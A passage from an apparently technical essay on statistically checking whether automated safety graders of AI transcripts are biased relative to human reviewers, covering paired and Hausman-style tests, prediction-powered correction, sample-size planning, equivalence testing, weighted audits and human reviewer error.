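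A quick way to approximate the test is to check whether the automated rate falls inside the confidence interval of the human-only estimate. Here the interval runs from 16.1% to 23.9%, which includes the automated rate of 23%. Hausman's test uses a shorter interval, but the difference is hardly noticeable when N is 25 times n. Hausman attributes a similar check, for least squares and instrumental variables, to the econometrician Denis Sargan.

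The standard error of the contrast is barely smaller than the human-only estimate's 2 points, even though both graders read the same 400 transcripts, because those transcripts make up only 4% of the ones behind the automated estimate. If the evaluators draw too many unsafe transcripts, the human-only estimate rises while the automated estimate hardly moves, so nearly all of that sampling error carries over into the contrast. Evaluators could usually detect such a draw from the automated grades of the 400 audited transcripts, and a more sensitive test on the same data uses those grades.

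## Comparing both graders on the same transcripts

The contrast in the previous section sets the human grades of 400 transcripts against the automated grades of 10,000. This mixes two comparisons. Let Ȳ be the average human grade in the audit sample, f̄_n the average automated grade in the audit sample and f̄_N the average automated grade of all the transcripts. Then

Ȳ − f̄_N = (Ȳ − f̄_n) + (f̄_n − f̄_N)

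The difference Ȳ − f̄_n compares the two graders on the same transcripts. The difference f̄_n − f̄_N compares the automated grader with itself on two sets of transcripts, so it depends only on which 400 transcripts the evaluators drew. It is zero in the running example because the grader labeled 23% of transcripts unsafe in both sets. The test still allowed for all the unrepresentative samples the evaluators might have drawn.

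An unrepresentative sample can hide a bias completely. Suppose the automated grader had labeled 108 of the 400 transcripts unsafe (27%) instead of 92. That is a little less than two standard errors from the expected 23%. If the reviewers had confirmed the grader's labels at the same rates as before, they would have labeled about 92 transcripts unsafe, or 23%. The raw contrast would then be 23% − 23% = 0, and the grader would appear unbiased. But on the 400 transcripts both graded, the automated grader would have labeled 27% unsafe and the reviewers 23%.

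### The paired difference

The obvious remedy is to compare the grades transcript by transcript. Let D = Y − f, which is 1 for a miss, −1 for a false alarm and 0 when the graders agree. In the example, the average of D is (8 − 20)/400, or −3 points. Its variance across transcripts, as *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) writes it out, is

σ_D² = σ_Y² + σ_f² − 2σ_Yf

For yes/no grades, this equals the share of disagreements minus the square of the gap, which is 28/400 − 0.03² = 0.0691 here. The variance of the average is 0.0691/400, which gives a standard error of 1.31 points. The test statistic is 0.03² divided by that variance, or 5.21, with a p-value of 0.022.

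The same 3-point gap had a standard error of 1.98 points and a p-value of 0.129 in the raw test. The data are identical, but the covariance between the graders is now divided by n instead of N, so it removes 25 times as much variance. This narrows the 95% confidence interval for the bias from between −0.9 and +6.9 points to between +0.4 and +5.6 points.

For yes/no grades, this is almost the same as McNemar's test, a standard method for paired data. McNemar's test uses only the disagreements:

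(20 − 8)² / (20 + 8) = 5.14

The result is slightly smaller than 5.21 because McNemar's version calculates the variance as if the true gap were zero. The 372 transcripts on which the graders agree don't enter the formula. If the grader is unbiased, each disagreement is equally likely to be a false alarm or a miss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 is then 3.6%. This exact calculation is safer than the chi-squared approximation when there are few disagreements.

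Published safety audits often include the counts needed for McNemar's test, even when the only summary they give is an agreement rate. *SARSteer* (2025) proposes a defense for audio-language models and reports that people and a language-model judge agreed on 90.8% of the 500 responses they both graded. Of the 46 disagreements, 43 were false alarms and 3 were misses. McNemar's statistic is 34.8, and by the coin-toss calculation, an unbiased judge would produce a split at least that uneven about once in two billion times.

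The test requires a random sample. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) instead drew 100 responses that its judge had labeled safe and 100 that it had labeled unsafe. It found 13 misses in the first group and 1 false alarm in the second, and concluded that its reported rates were mild underestimates. But an unbiased judge would not generally produce equal numbers of misses and false alarms in a sample drawn this way, and the 14 disagreements don't directly give the size of the bias. Suppose the judge labeled 10% of a model's responses unsafe, and the same 13% of safe labels and 1% of unsafe labels were wrong. The true rate would then be about 22%, so the judged rate would be more than a mild underestimate.

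### The corrected estimate

Once evaluators have measured the gap, they can also subtract it. The corrected estimate from the first section is

f̄_N + (Ȳ − f̄_n)

or 23% − 3 points = 20%. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this into a general method for combining a few trusted labels with many machine predictions. The underlying idea is older. Survey statisticians call the same formula the difference estimator, as *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* points out.

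The corrected estimate is unbiased whatever errors the grader makes, provided that the audit sample is random and nobody adjusted the grader to fit it. Because the audit sample is drawn at random from the same transcripts, f̄_N and f̄_n have the same average over many repetitions. They therefore cancel on average, leaving the average of Ȳ, which is θ. A grader that labeled every transcript unsafe would give an automated estimate of 100% and a gap of −80 points, so the corrected estimate would still be 20%.

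A bad grader does make the estimate noisier. If the audited transcripts are separate from the N others, Angelopoulos, Bates and their coauthors give its variance as

σ_D²/n + σ_f²/N

In the example, this variance is 0.0691/400 + 0.1771/10,000 = 0.00019, so the standard error is 1.38 points, compared with 2.0 for the human-only estimate. People would have to review about 840 transcripts to reach the same precision without the automated grades. The 400 audited transcripts are actually part of the 10,000. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* gives a variance formula for that design, which yields a standard error of 1.35 points, equivalent to about 880 human reviews.

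An older correction works backward from the grader's sensitivity and specificity. The Rogan–Gladen estimate, from epidemiology, is

(automated rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example it is (0.23 + 0.9375 − 1) / 0.8375, which is also 20%, but its standard error is 1.60 points. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that when people grade a random sample of the same data, this estimate always has a higher variance in large samples than the prediction-powered correction.

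The economists Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) apply the same idea to regressions in *Large Language Models*. They consider a researcher who uses a language model to label congressional bills by topic, then relates topic to the sponsor's party. The researcher labels a small random sample of the bills by hand, estimates how much the model's errors shift the regression coefficient, and subtracts that amount. In a regression with only a constant, the result is the corrected estimate.

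They argue for always doing this as much to keep researchers honest as to improve precision. They found that changing the prompt or the model could change the size and even the sign of a coefficient, so a researcher could keep trying prompts until the result looked right. After correction, the estimates from all prompts target the same quantity. In safety evaluations, a developer could otherwise pick whichever grader gives the lowest unsafe rate. With correction, the hate-speech estimates described earlier, which shifted with the instructions, would all have centered on the true 43.0%.

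*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the correction in hypothesis tests on safety labels for responses from the language model Alpaca 7B. It tests whether the model's unsafe rate exceeds a chosen threshold, not whether the grader is biased.

To test the grader, we can put the corrected estimate in the place of the human-only estimate in Hausman's comparison. The contrast with the automated estimate is then

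f̄_N + (Ȳ − f̄_n) − f̄_N = Ȳ − f̄_n

This is the paired difference. The paired test is therefore also a Hausman test, with a better choice of b₁.

### How much weight the automated grades should get

The corrected estimate is not always better than the human-only one. Take the grader from the previous section that labels a random 20% of transcripts unsafe. Subtracting its grades from the human ones only adds noise, and the standard error rises from 2.0 points to 2.8. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the correction a weight λ:

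Ȳ + λ × (f̄_N − f̄_n)

With λ = 0 this is the human-only estimate, and with λ = 1 it is the plain corrected estimate. Any fixed λ leaves it unbiased, because f̄_N − f̄_n averages zero. Subtracting the automated estimate gives a whole family of Hausman contrasts:

q(λ) = Ȳ − λ × f̄_n − (1 − λ) × f̄_N

The raw contrast is q(0) and the paired difference is q(1). All of them estimate the same thing, the grader's bias with its sign reversed, but with different precision. When the audit sample is part of the full set, a little algebra gives

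V(q) = (1/n − 1/N) × Var(Y − λf) + σ_D²/N

Only Var(Y − λf) depends on λ, and it is smallest when

λ = σ_Yf / σ_f²

In the example, the weight is 0.134/0.177, or about 0.76. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) derives the same weight for many kinds of corrected estimates. The version in *PPI++* assumes separate sets and also divides by 1 + n/N, which would make the weight 0.73.

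For a yes/no grader, the best weight is the difference between the rates at which reviewers label flagged and unflagged transcripts unsafe. The reviewers labeled 78.3% of the transcripts flagged by the automated grader unsafe and 2.6% of the rest, a difference of 75.7 points. Each extra flagged transcript in the audit sample therefore adds about 0.76 unsafe transcripts to the expected human count. The raw test doesn't adjust for a sample with too many or too few flagged transcripts, while the paired test adjusts by a full transcript for each extra or missing one, which is too much.

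The table compares the three tests on the running example, where the gap is 3 points for every λ because the draw was balanced. The last column shows the gap each test would measure in the lopsided draw with 108 flagged transcripts.

| Test | λ | Standard error (points) | Gap in standard errors | p-value | Gap in the lopsided draw (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw contrast | 0 | 1.98 | 1.5 | 0.129 | 0 |
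| Tuned contrast | 0.76 | 1.21 | 2.5 | 0.014 | 3 |
| Paired difference | 1 | 1.31 | 2.3 | 0.022 | 4 |

The same weight also gives the most precise corrected estimate. Its standard error is 1.25 points, equivalent to about 1,020 human reviews. Chen and colleagues show that for yes/no grades the tuned estimate reaches the lowest variance attainable in large samples. It is also consistent whether or not the grader is biased, so it is the best available b₁ for a Hausman test. (This doesn't rescue Hausman's subtraction. Because the contrast is now less noisy, the shortcut understates its variance by about 6% instead of 2%.)

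Zou and colleagues say that such estimates are generally not efficient, which appears to contradict Chen and colleagues' result. But that result covers only analysts who see the two sets of grades and nothing else. An analyst who also used the transcripts, for example their length or subject, might predict the human grades better and get a more precise estimate.

Tuning adds some error because evaluators have to estimate λ from the same limited set of human reviews. Ludwig and colleagues write that a "free-lunch is possible" if the labels are accurate enough. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with normally distributed data, the tuned estimate beats the human-only one only if the correlation between human and automated grades exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human reviews. This threshold is 0.24 with 20 reviews and 0.05 with 400. The correlation in the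 example is 0.80, so 400 reviews are more than enough. Mani and colleagues also found that using the same reviews to choose λ and calculate the estimate introduces a small bias and tends to make confidence intervals too narrow. To address this, they split the reviews in half, choose λ on each half for use on the other, and average the results.

The paired test avoids the issue because it fixes λ at 1, and it loses little precision when the grader is good. It is more precise than the raw test whenever the best weight is above one half. Evaluators with results from an earlier audit could use those to fix λ instead. Either way, they should choose the test before they see the human grades, because the p-values in the table run from 0.014 to 0.129 and someone who wanted the grader to pass could report the raw contrast.

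### How many human reviews the automated grades can replace

In the example, 400 reviews combined with 10,000 automated grades are worth about 1,020 reviews alone. More automated grades would barely help. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that the saving can never exceed a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the human and automated grades. Here ρ² is 0.63 and the ceiling is 2.7, so with unlimited automated grading the 400 reviews would be worth about 1,090. The ceiling applies to every unbiased estimate built from random samples of the two kinds of yes/no grade.

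Their main result concerns graders that are no better than the model they grade. If the grader agrees with the trusted labels at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model gets a good score, then ρ² is at most 0.5 and no such method can cut the number of human labels by more than half. In a safety evaluation, a good score means a safe response, so the second condition is met when the grader makes at least as many errors as there are unsafe responses.

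The running example doesn't meet this condition, because the grader is wrong on 7% of transcripts and 20% are unsafe. The saving can therefore exceed two. With the same error rate, the limit would apply if the tested model were unsafe 7% of the time or less. If a model is unsafe once in a hundred responses, a grader would need to be more than 99% accurate to avoid the limit. Dorner and colleagues also give a limit of four for graders that make half as many errors as there are unsafe responses.

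We can calculate the ceiling for the five automated graders in the first section's red-teaming comparison, where a researcher labeled 48 of 1,040 responses as successful attacks.

| Automated grader | Total errors | Bias (points) | Largest possible saving (factor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o judge, yes/no, with stated criteria | 17 | −0.1 | 2.94 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 23 | +1.6 | 2.72 |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | −1.4 | 1.80 |
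| GPT-4o judge, 1–5 scale, no stated criteria | 32 | 0.0 | 1.73 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 80 | +1.0 | 1.04 |

The factor-of-two limit strictly applies only to OpenAI Moderation, the one grader that makes more than 48 errors, but two others also stay below a factor of two. The order differs from a ranking by bias. Llama Guard 3 would be a better basis for a corrected estimate than the 1–5 judge, even though only Llama Guard 3 is biased. Correction removes a steady bias without requiring more reviews, while errors that cancel in the total still add noise.

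A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that a grader will reduce the number of human labels needed. If 1% of responses are unsafe and a grader flags a random 1%, it agrees with the reviewers on 98% of transcripts and is unbiased, but its grades are useless for correction. Rare behavior can also be a problem for graders that do read the transcripts. In the first section's example, where 0.1% of items break the rules, the content labeler would make the plain corrected estimate about 5% noisier than an estimate from human labels alone. With the best weight, about 0.47, it could still reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of up to 1.7.

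Measured savings have mostly been modest. Dorner and colleagues tested language-model judges on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons. With yes/no grades, the ceiling exceeded two only when leading models of the time judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. In the earlier studies they review, the gain in effective sample size rarely exceeded 50%. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found only a marginal improvement from tuning when a language model's preferences correlated weakly with people's.

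Some of these results are about older judges, and the limit has exceptions. A safety grader may have a much easier job than the model it grades, since recognizing instructions for a weapon is probably easier than refusing to give them under every kind of attack. Graders that report a probability instead of a yes/no answer also save more human labels. In one of Dorner and colleagues' experiments, using probabilities raised the saving to slightly more than a factor of two for a tested model only 5% less accurate than its judge.

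The saving also does not carry over from one tested model to another. Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the tuned correction generally needs human labels for responses from the model under evaluation. An evaluator comparing five models would need five audit samples, each with its own estimate of the grader's bias.

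## How many human reviews are needed, and how to choose them

The paired test on the 400 reviews in the running example gave a p-value of 0.022, partly by luck. If the grader's true bias is 3 points, a paired test on 400 random transcripts detects it only about 63% of the time, and the raw contrast about 33%. If the true bias is 1 point, the paired test detects it about 12% of the time.

### Sample size for detecting a bias

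Because the measured gap scatters around the true bias, a test at the 5% level finds a bias of exactly 1.96 standard errors, its rejection threshold, only half the time. For an 80% chance, the bias has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. The standard error is σ/√n, so a bias of size δ requires

n ≈ 7.85σ²/δ²

where 7.85 is 2.80 squared. For the paired test, σ² is roughly the share of transcripts on which the graders disagree, 0.07 in the example. For the raw contrast, it is roughly the variance of the human grades, 0.16.

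| Bias to detect (points) | Reviews, paired test | Reviews, raw contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 610 | 1,400 |
| 2 | 1,370 | 3,140 |
| 1 | 5,500 | 12,600 |

The raw figures assume far more automated grades than human reviews. With only 10,000 transcripts, the overlap between the two samples lowers the last figure to about 7,300, which is still most of the dataset. The paired test needs far fewer reviews, but one person doing 400 a week would still take more than three months to finish 5,500. Evaluators who care only about these 10,000 transcripts, and not about what else the tested model might produce, could stop at about 3,550.

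The formula needs a disagreement rate before the audit has measured one, and a pilot can estimate it only roughly. The example's 28 disagreements in 400 are compatible with a true rate from 5% to 10%, so detecting a 1-point bias could require between 3,800 and 7,800 reviews. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, warns that a pilot that makes the automated grader look better than it is leads to too few human reviews, and suggests planning with a deliberately pessimistic value.

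General-purpose calculators can also overestimate how many reviews are needed. The Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates how many items are needed to detect a gap between two models, and its default formula treats the two sets of scores as independent. For rates of 20% and 23%, such a formula gives about 2,940 items, nearly five times what the paired test needs. The library's simulation option allows for correlated scores and would be the better choice here.

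The literature also gives much smaller numbers, but these are usually, as in the three examples here, sample sizes for a corrected estimate, which stays valid however biased the grader is. Showing that the grader needs no correction takes far more data. Dell and Rambachan write that a couple of hundred careful annotations are often enough for a yes/no label. In one of Kim's examples, 65 human reviews and 2,000 automated grades are together as informative as 200 human reviews, if the squared correlation between the human and automated grades is 0.70. Lee and colleagues need about 200 human reviews for a confidence interval less than 10 points wide, with a grader that has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%.

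### Equivalence testing

As Hausman warned, a test that does not reject may have lacked power. If the evaluators in the example had reviewed 50 transcripts instead of 400, they would expect three or four disagreements. The exact McNemar's test cannot reject at the 5% level with fewer than six disagreements, even if all of them are false alarms, so it would pass this grader about 98% of the time despite its 3-point bias. Someone who wanted a grader to pass could therefore make that more likely by reviewing fewer transcripts.

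Published work sometimes treats a failure to reject as proof of no difference. Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, compared language models as annotators to see whether openly available ones could replace proprietary ones. They counted two models as statistically equivalent if the confidence interval for the difference in performance included zero. Noisier data widen that interval, so they make a finding of equivalence more likely under this rule.

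Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof by requiring evidence that the bias is small. The analyst chooses an equivalence margin, the largest tolerable bias, and tests the null hypothesis that the bias is at least that large in either direction. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) describes this test for comparisons between language models and people, with a typical margin of 0.01 for responses on a scale from 0 to 1. For an unsafe rate, that would be 1 percentage point.

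The usual procedure is called two one-sided tests, or TOST. One test checks whether the bias is above the lower end of the margin, and the other whether it is below the upper end. The grader passes only if both reject their null hypotheses. If each test uses the 5% level, this is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the bias to lie entirely inside the margin. (The interval is 90% and not 95% because the true bias cannot be beyond both ends at once.)

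In the running example, the 90% interval from the paired test is +0.8 to +5.2 points, so the grader would fail with any margin below 5.2 points. Evaluators have to fix the margin before the audit, because afterward they can always choose one wide enough for the grader to pass.

If the true bias is zero, the number of reviews for an 80% chance of passing is

n ≈ 8.56σ²/margin²

This gives about 6,000 reviews for a 1-point margin and 670 for a 3-point margin. If the grader has a true bias of half a point, passing with a 1-point margin would take about 17,300 reviews, because the bias is then only half a point from the edge of the margin.

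Reviewing 6,000 transcripts gives a human-only estimate with a standard error of 0.52 points, not much worse than the automated estimate's 0.42. Reviewing that many to justify automated grading therefore makes sense only if later evaluations can rely on the result.

There is no standard way to choose the margin. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) derives it from how much agreement scores vary between separate groups of human annotators. An auditor could similarly ask two teams of reviewers to grade the same transcripts and accept a bias no larger than the typical gap between their rates. This bases the margin on measured human disagreement, but it also makes the test easier to pass when reviewers are less consistent. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) instead gives the language model an advantage that reflects the cost and effort of human annotation.

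For safety evaluations, it seems better to start from the decision the unsafe rate will inform. If a developer wants to report that a new model is 2 points safer than the old one, a margin of 3 points is too wide, however much the automated grader saves. A margin of half a point would be comfortably small, but would require about 24,000 human reviews at a 7% disagreement rate.

### When misses cost more than false alarms

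A grader that understates the unsafe rate may lead a developer to release a dangerous model, while one that overstates it may only cause delay and extra work. Evaluators who consider understatement the worse error could use a non-inferiority test, which has a one-sided margin and requires only that the grader not understate the rate by more than, say, 1 point. This takes about 4,300 reviews if the true bias is zero, and far fewer if the grader tends to overstate. The grader in the running example passes with its 400 reviews, because the lower end of its interval is +0.8 points.

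Whether a test is one-sided or two-sided can decide the result. *AltRA-Test* (2026) checks whether replacing a human annotator with a language model lowers the agreement within a panel. The standard version is one-sided, so a model that raises agreement passes. In a simulated case with a model better than the human annotators, 98.4% of runs passed the one-sided test, but 3.0% passed the two-sided test, which also requires that agreement not rise by more than the margin.

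A one-sided test is too lenient for most audits because a grader that labeled every transcript unsafe would pass. An inflated rate for an old model also makes its replacement look like an improvement, so overstating the rate is not always the cautious error. Evaluators could set unequal limits, such as allowing the grader to understate the rate by at most 1 point and overstate it by at most 3. The grader in the example would fail because its interval extends to +5.2 points, above the upper limit.

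Neither kind of margin limits the number of misses, because false alarms can offset them. If people will rely on the grader to find individual unsafe responses, the audit needs a separate limit on misses. In the running example, the grader missed 8 of 400 transcripts (2%), so the evaluators can be 95% confident that misses make up no more than about 3.6% of all transcripts.

### Random samples and weighted samples

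All these calculations assume that the reviewers read a random sample. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, calls random selection "not optional" and recommends at least 30 human labels per condition for corrected statistics to be reliable. But 30 reviews of the example's grader would find only about two disagreements, too few to judge its bias.

Random does not have to mean that every transcript has the same chance of review. The grader's errors are concentrated among the transcripts it flagged, where 22% of its labels are wrong, compared with 2.6% elsewhere. Evaluators can therefore review flagged transcripts more heavily, as long as they record each transcript's probability of selection and weight the results by its inverse:

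estimated bias = (1/N) × sum of (f − Y)/π

where the sum covers the reviewed transcripts and π is the probability that a given transcript was selected.

Suppose reviewers read 200 of the 2,300 flagged transcripts and 200 of the 7,700 others. They would find about 43 false alarms and 5 misses. Each reviewed flagged transcript represents 11.5 transcripts and each reviewed unflagged one represents 38.5, so the weighted totals are about 495 false alarms and 193 misses. The difference is 302 of 10,000 transcripts, a bias of about 3 points. Without the weights, the estimate would be 9.5 points (38 of 400).

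Weighting can change the results substantially. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, used language models to scan transcripts for flaws in the tests, then had people check samples of flagged and unflagged transcripts. For one type of flaw, ambiguous answer formats, a scanner caught 14 of the 20 cases that people confirmed, or 70%. After weighting, its estimated sensitivity was 25%, because each missed case represented many unflagged transcripts that nobody had read. Weighting can also change estimates of how common a problem is. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) found major errors in 6.9% of a sample that deliberately included many high-risk passages, but the weighted rate was 2.9%.

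In the running example, reviewing 200 flagged and 200 unflagged transcripts gives a standard error of 1.10 points, compared with 1.31 for the paired test on a simple random sample. A simple random sample would need about 570 reviews to match the precision of these 400. The best possible split follows Neyman allocation, which assigns reviews to each group in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its errors. That would be 175 flagged and 225 unflagged transcripts, which is hardly more precise than an even split.

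A bad split between flagged and unflagged transcripts loses much more precision than a good one gains. With 380 reviews of flagged transcripts and only 20 of unflagged ones, each of the 20 would represent 385 unflagged transcripts, and a single miss would move the estimated bias by almost 4 points. The standard error would be 2.8 points, larger than with 100 random reviews. Kim found something similar when dividing reviews between a type of task where automated grades predicted human grades well and one where they did not. For the same precision, the best allocation needed 94 reviews and a poor one needed 195. Compared with equal sampling rates, the best allocation never saved more than about 13%.

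Evaluators may not know in advance which kind of error matters most, so *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) uses two waves of review. In a pilot audit of 350 LinkedIn records labeled by the language model Qwen, misses accounted for an estimated 91% of the bias, so the second wave went to unflagged records. Pilot estimates can be wrong, however. In a simulation where misses caused 12% of the bias, an audit of 400 records put their share at 45%, and an audit of 1,500 still put it at 21%. Both flagged and unflagged records should therefore get some reviews, whatever the pilot finds.

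Lee and colleagues also use a pilot, but they divide the later reviews between items with positive true labels and items with negative ones. This is possible when people have already labeled the examples. In a new audit, evaluators don't know the true labels until the reviews are done, so they can only divide transcripts by features they can already see, such as the automated grade.

### Reviewing only the flagged transcripts

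If reviewers see only the transcripts the grader flagged, the unflagged ones have no chance of selection, and no weight can make up for their absence. The researchers in the jailbreak audit mentioned earlier chose transcripts this way. Doing so spares reviewers from reading thousands of harmless transcripts and still captures most of the unsafe responses. Dell and Rambachan describe the same mistake in economics, where researchers often annotate only texts that contain certain keywords and then apply the correction to all texts.

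In the running example, reviewers who read only flagged transcripts would find that 78.3% of them are unsafe, which is the grader's precision. Multiplying this by the flagged rate of 23% gives 18%, but the unsafe rate in the audit sample is 20%. The other 2 points are unsafe transcripts that the grader didn't flag. The evaluators would conclude that the grader overstates the unsafe rate by 5 points rather than 3, and their corrected estimate would be too low.

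Reviewing more of the flagged responses would not help, because the only errors reviewers can find there are false alarms. Even the unbiased grader from the first section, with 14 misses and 14 false alarms, would appear to overstate the unsafe rate, since multiplying its 20% flagged rate by its 82.5% precision gives 16.5%. This product is useful only as a lower limit on the unsafe rate.

### Several responses to the same prompt

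Evaluators often collect several responses to each prompt. If an automated grader misreads one response, it may well misread the others to the same prompt in the same way, so ten such reviews provide less information than ten reviews from different prompts. When reviewers read m responses to every selected prompt and the grading errors within a prompt have correlation r, the variance increases by a factor of

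1 + (m − 1) × r

With 10 responses per prompt and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8. Reviewing all 10 responses to each of 40 prompts would then take 400 reviews but give only as much information as about 143 independent ones. The standard error of the paired gap would rise from 1.31 to 2.2 points, and the p-value for the 3-point gap would rise from 0.022 to 0.17.

A correlation of 0.2 is plausible, although the best evidence concerns test scores, not grading errors. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors that allow for related questions. On MGSM, a mathematics test with 250 problems, each in ten languages, the standard error was 1.9 times the usual one, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error was three times the usual one.

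Evaluators can avoid most of this loss by spreading the reviews across prompts. If the 10,000 transcripts are 10 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, a simple random sample of 400 contains few responses that share a prompt, and the variance rises by only about 7%. Drawing 400 prompts and reviewing one response to each avoids this increase. If the reviews are already grouped by prompt, the analyst can add up the grading errors for each prompt and calculate the variance from those totals.

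### Rare behavior

If reviewers find no disagreements in n random transcripts, they can be 95% confident that the true disagreement rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 reviews without a disagreement, the rate could still be as high as 1%. Fewer reviews give a weaker limit. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) had people check 25 apparent false alarms and found that none were genuine, but by the same rule the true rate could still have been as high as 12%.

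If the tested model is unsafe in 0.5% of its responses, even a 1% disagreement rate is twice the unsafe rate. A grader that labeled everything safe would miss every unsafe response, yet it would agree with the reviewers on all 300 transcripts in 22% of audits, because those samples would contain nothing unsafe.

Mohl and colleagues use the same reasoning to plan their reviews, but allow for reviewers who miss flaws. To rule out a 5% rate of flaws after finding none, they need 59 transcripts if reviewers catch every flaw and 119 if they catch half. Measuring a grader's sensitivity is harder because only transcripts confirmed to have the flaw count. They recommend about 100 confirmed cases, which would take 1,000 random reviews if 10% of transcripts have the flaw and 20,000 if 0.5% do. Even with extra sampling of flagged transcripts, they struggled to find 100 cases.

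The number of reviews needed to detect a bias similarly grows as the unsafe rate falls. A 1-point bias matters little when the unsafe rate is 20%, but it is twice as large as an unsafe rate of 0.5%, so evaluators need to detect smaller biases when the rate is lower. Suppose they want to detect a bias equal to a tenth of the unsafe rate, and disagreements are 35% as common as unsafe responses, as in the running example. They need about 1,370 reviews when the unsafe rate is 20% and about 55,000 when it is 0.5%.

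Reviewing every flagged transcript is often practical when the behavior is rare, but it reveals only the grader's false alarms, not its misses. Suppose 50 of 10,000 responses are unsafe and the grader flags 60. Reviewers can read all 60 and count the false alarms exactly, but any misses are among the other 9,940. If they read 300 of these and find no unsafe responses, there could still be almost 100 misses, about twice the total number of unsafe responses. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of five misses, they would have to read about 4,500.

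Reviewers can find misses efficiently if they have good clues about where to look. Dell and Rambachan suggest sampling more heavily from items on which several models disagree, or whose content is close to the topic of interest by a numerical measure of similarity. In a safety audit, reviewers could focus on transcripts that the grader almost flagged or that a second grader did flag. Every other transcript still needs some chance of review, and the few that reviewers read from that group will carry large weights.

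Another approach is to generate more of the rare responses. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) do this in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* by repeatedly shifting the sampling budget toward partly written responses that seem likely to end in the failure of interest. They found this more efficient and reliable than ordinary random sampling for estimating the probability of rare failures. An audit could probably use responses collected this way if it kept the sampling weights.

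Artificial examples are easier to produce but can make a grader look better than it is. Mohl and colleagues created transcripts with deliberate flaws while developing their scanners. The scanners flagged almost all the transcripts in which the model had been told to reveal the flaw, but these were much less realistic. The researchers left all artificial transcripts out of their final performance figures.

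Perfect agreement in the audit sample also causes a technical problem because the estimated variance of the gap is then zero, and software may report the grader's bias as exactly zero with no uncertainty. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary transcripts to the reviewed ones, one false alarm and one miss, and disclosing this. For 300 reviews without a disagreement, this gives a 95% confidence interval for the bias of about ±0.9 percentage points, close to the 1% limit from the rule of three.

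## When the human reviewers are wrong

So far, the human grades have counted as correct by definition. To examine them, we need a standard that both graders can miss. Let T be the correct label of a transcript, 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. Nobody observes T directly. For subjective labels, Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, define it as the verdict that a chosen expert procedure would reach, and that definition works here too. Each grade is then the correct label plus an error:

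Y = T + human error

f = T + automated error

When we subtract one grade from the other, T disappears:

Y − f = human error − automated error

The paired contrast is the average of Y − f over the audit sample, so it estimates the reviewers' bias minus the grader's bias. It isolates the grader's bias only if the reviewers' errors average zero, which is Hausman's consistency condition applied to an audit. The two sets of grades are not enough to confirm this condition, because T cancels out of Y − f.

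### How a good grader fails and a bad one passes

The table shows what an audit would report, apart from sampling error, if the true unsafe rate is 20%.

| Case | Reviewers' rate | Grader's rate | Grader's bias according to the audit (points) | Grader's actual bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reviewers, biased grader | 20% | 23% | +3 | +3 |
| Reviewers miss a fifth of unsafe transcripts, perfect grader | 16% | 20% | +4 | 0 |
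| Reviewers miss a fifth, grader misses a tenth | 16% | 18% | +2 | −2 |
| Both miss a fifth | 16% | 16% | 0 | −4 |

The test works as intended only when the reviewers are reliable. Suppose the transcripts are long records of an AI agent at work, and the reviewers overlook the unsafe act in one of every five unsafe transcripts. In a sample of 400 with 80 unsafe transcripts, they find 64. A perfect grader finds all 80, so the audit counts the extra 16 as false alarms and finds no misses. An unbiased grader would produce such a one-sided split about once in 33,000 times, so the evaluators would reject a grader that made no mistakes. They would then lower its accurate estimate of the unsafe share from 20% to 16%.

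The 3-point gap in the running example could have a similar cause. If those reviewers missed a fifth of the unsafe transcripts and flagged no safe ones, their 20% would correspond to a true rate of 25%. The grader's 23% would then be 2 points too low, although it appeared 3 points too high in the audit.

If the grader misses the same unsafe acts as the reviewers, the two agree on every transcript and the contrast is zero. The test can also miss errors on different transcripts. If the grader and the reviewers each independently miss a fifth of the unsafe transcripts, each will find about 13 that the other missed. The grader passes the test because the disagreements split evenly, though the 26 disagreements do show that the grader, the reviewers or both are making mistakes.

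Human reviewers and the grader can plausibly make the same errors when the grading criterion is unclear, such as whether violent fiction counts as harmful. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) assumes that errors caused by an ambiguous task are systematic and tend to appear in both human and model labels. It therefore uses the systematic errors of a new pair of human annotators to estimate how much of the model's error comes from the task itself.

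### Sueishi's results

Economists have the same problem with instrumental variables. The June 2026 revision of *On the Informativeness of Specification Tests for Estimator Validity*, by Naoya Sueishi, examines what a Hausman test can show without assuming that the safe estimate is really safe.

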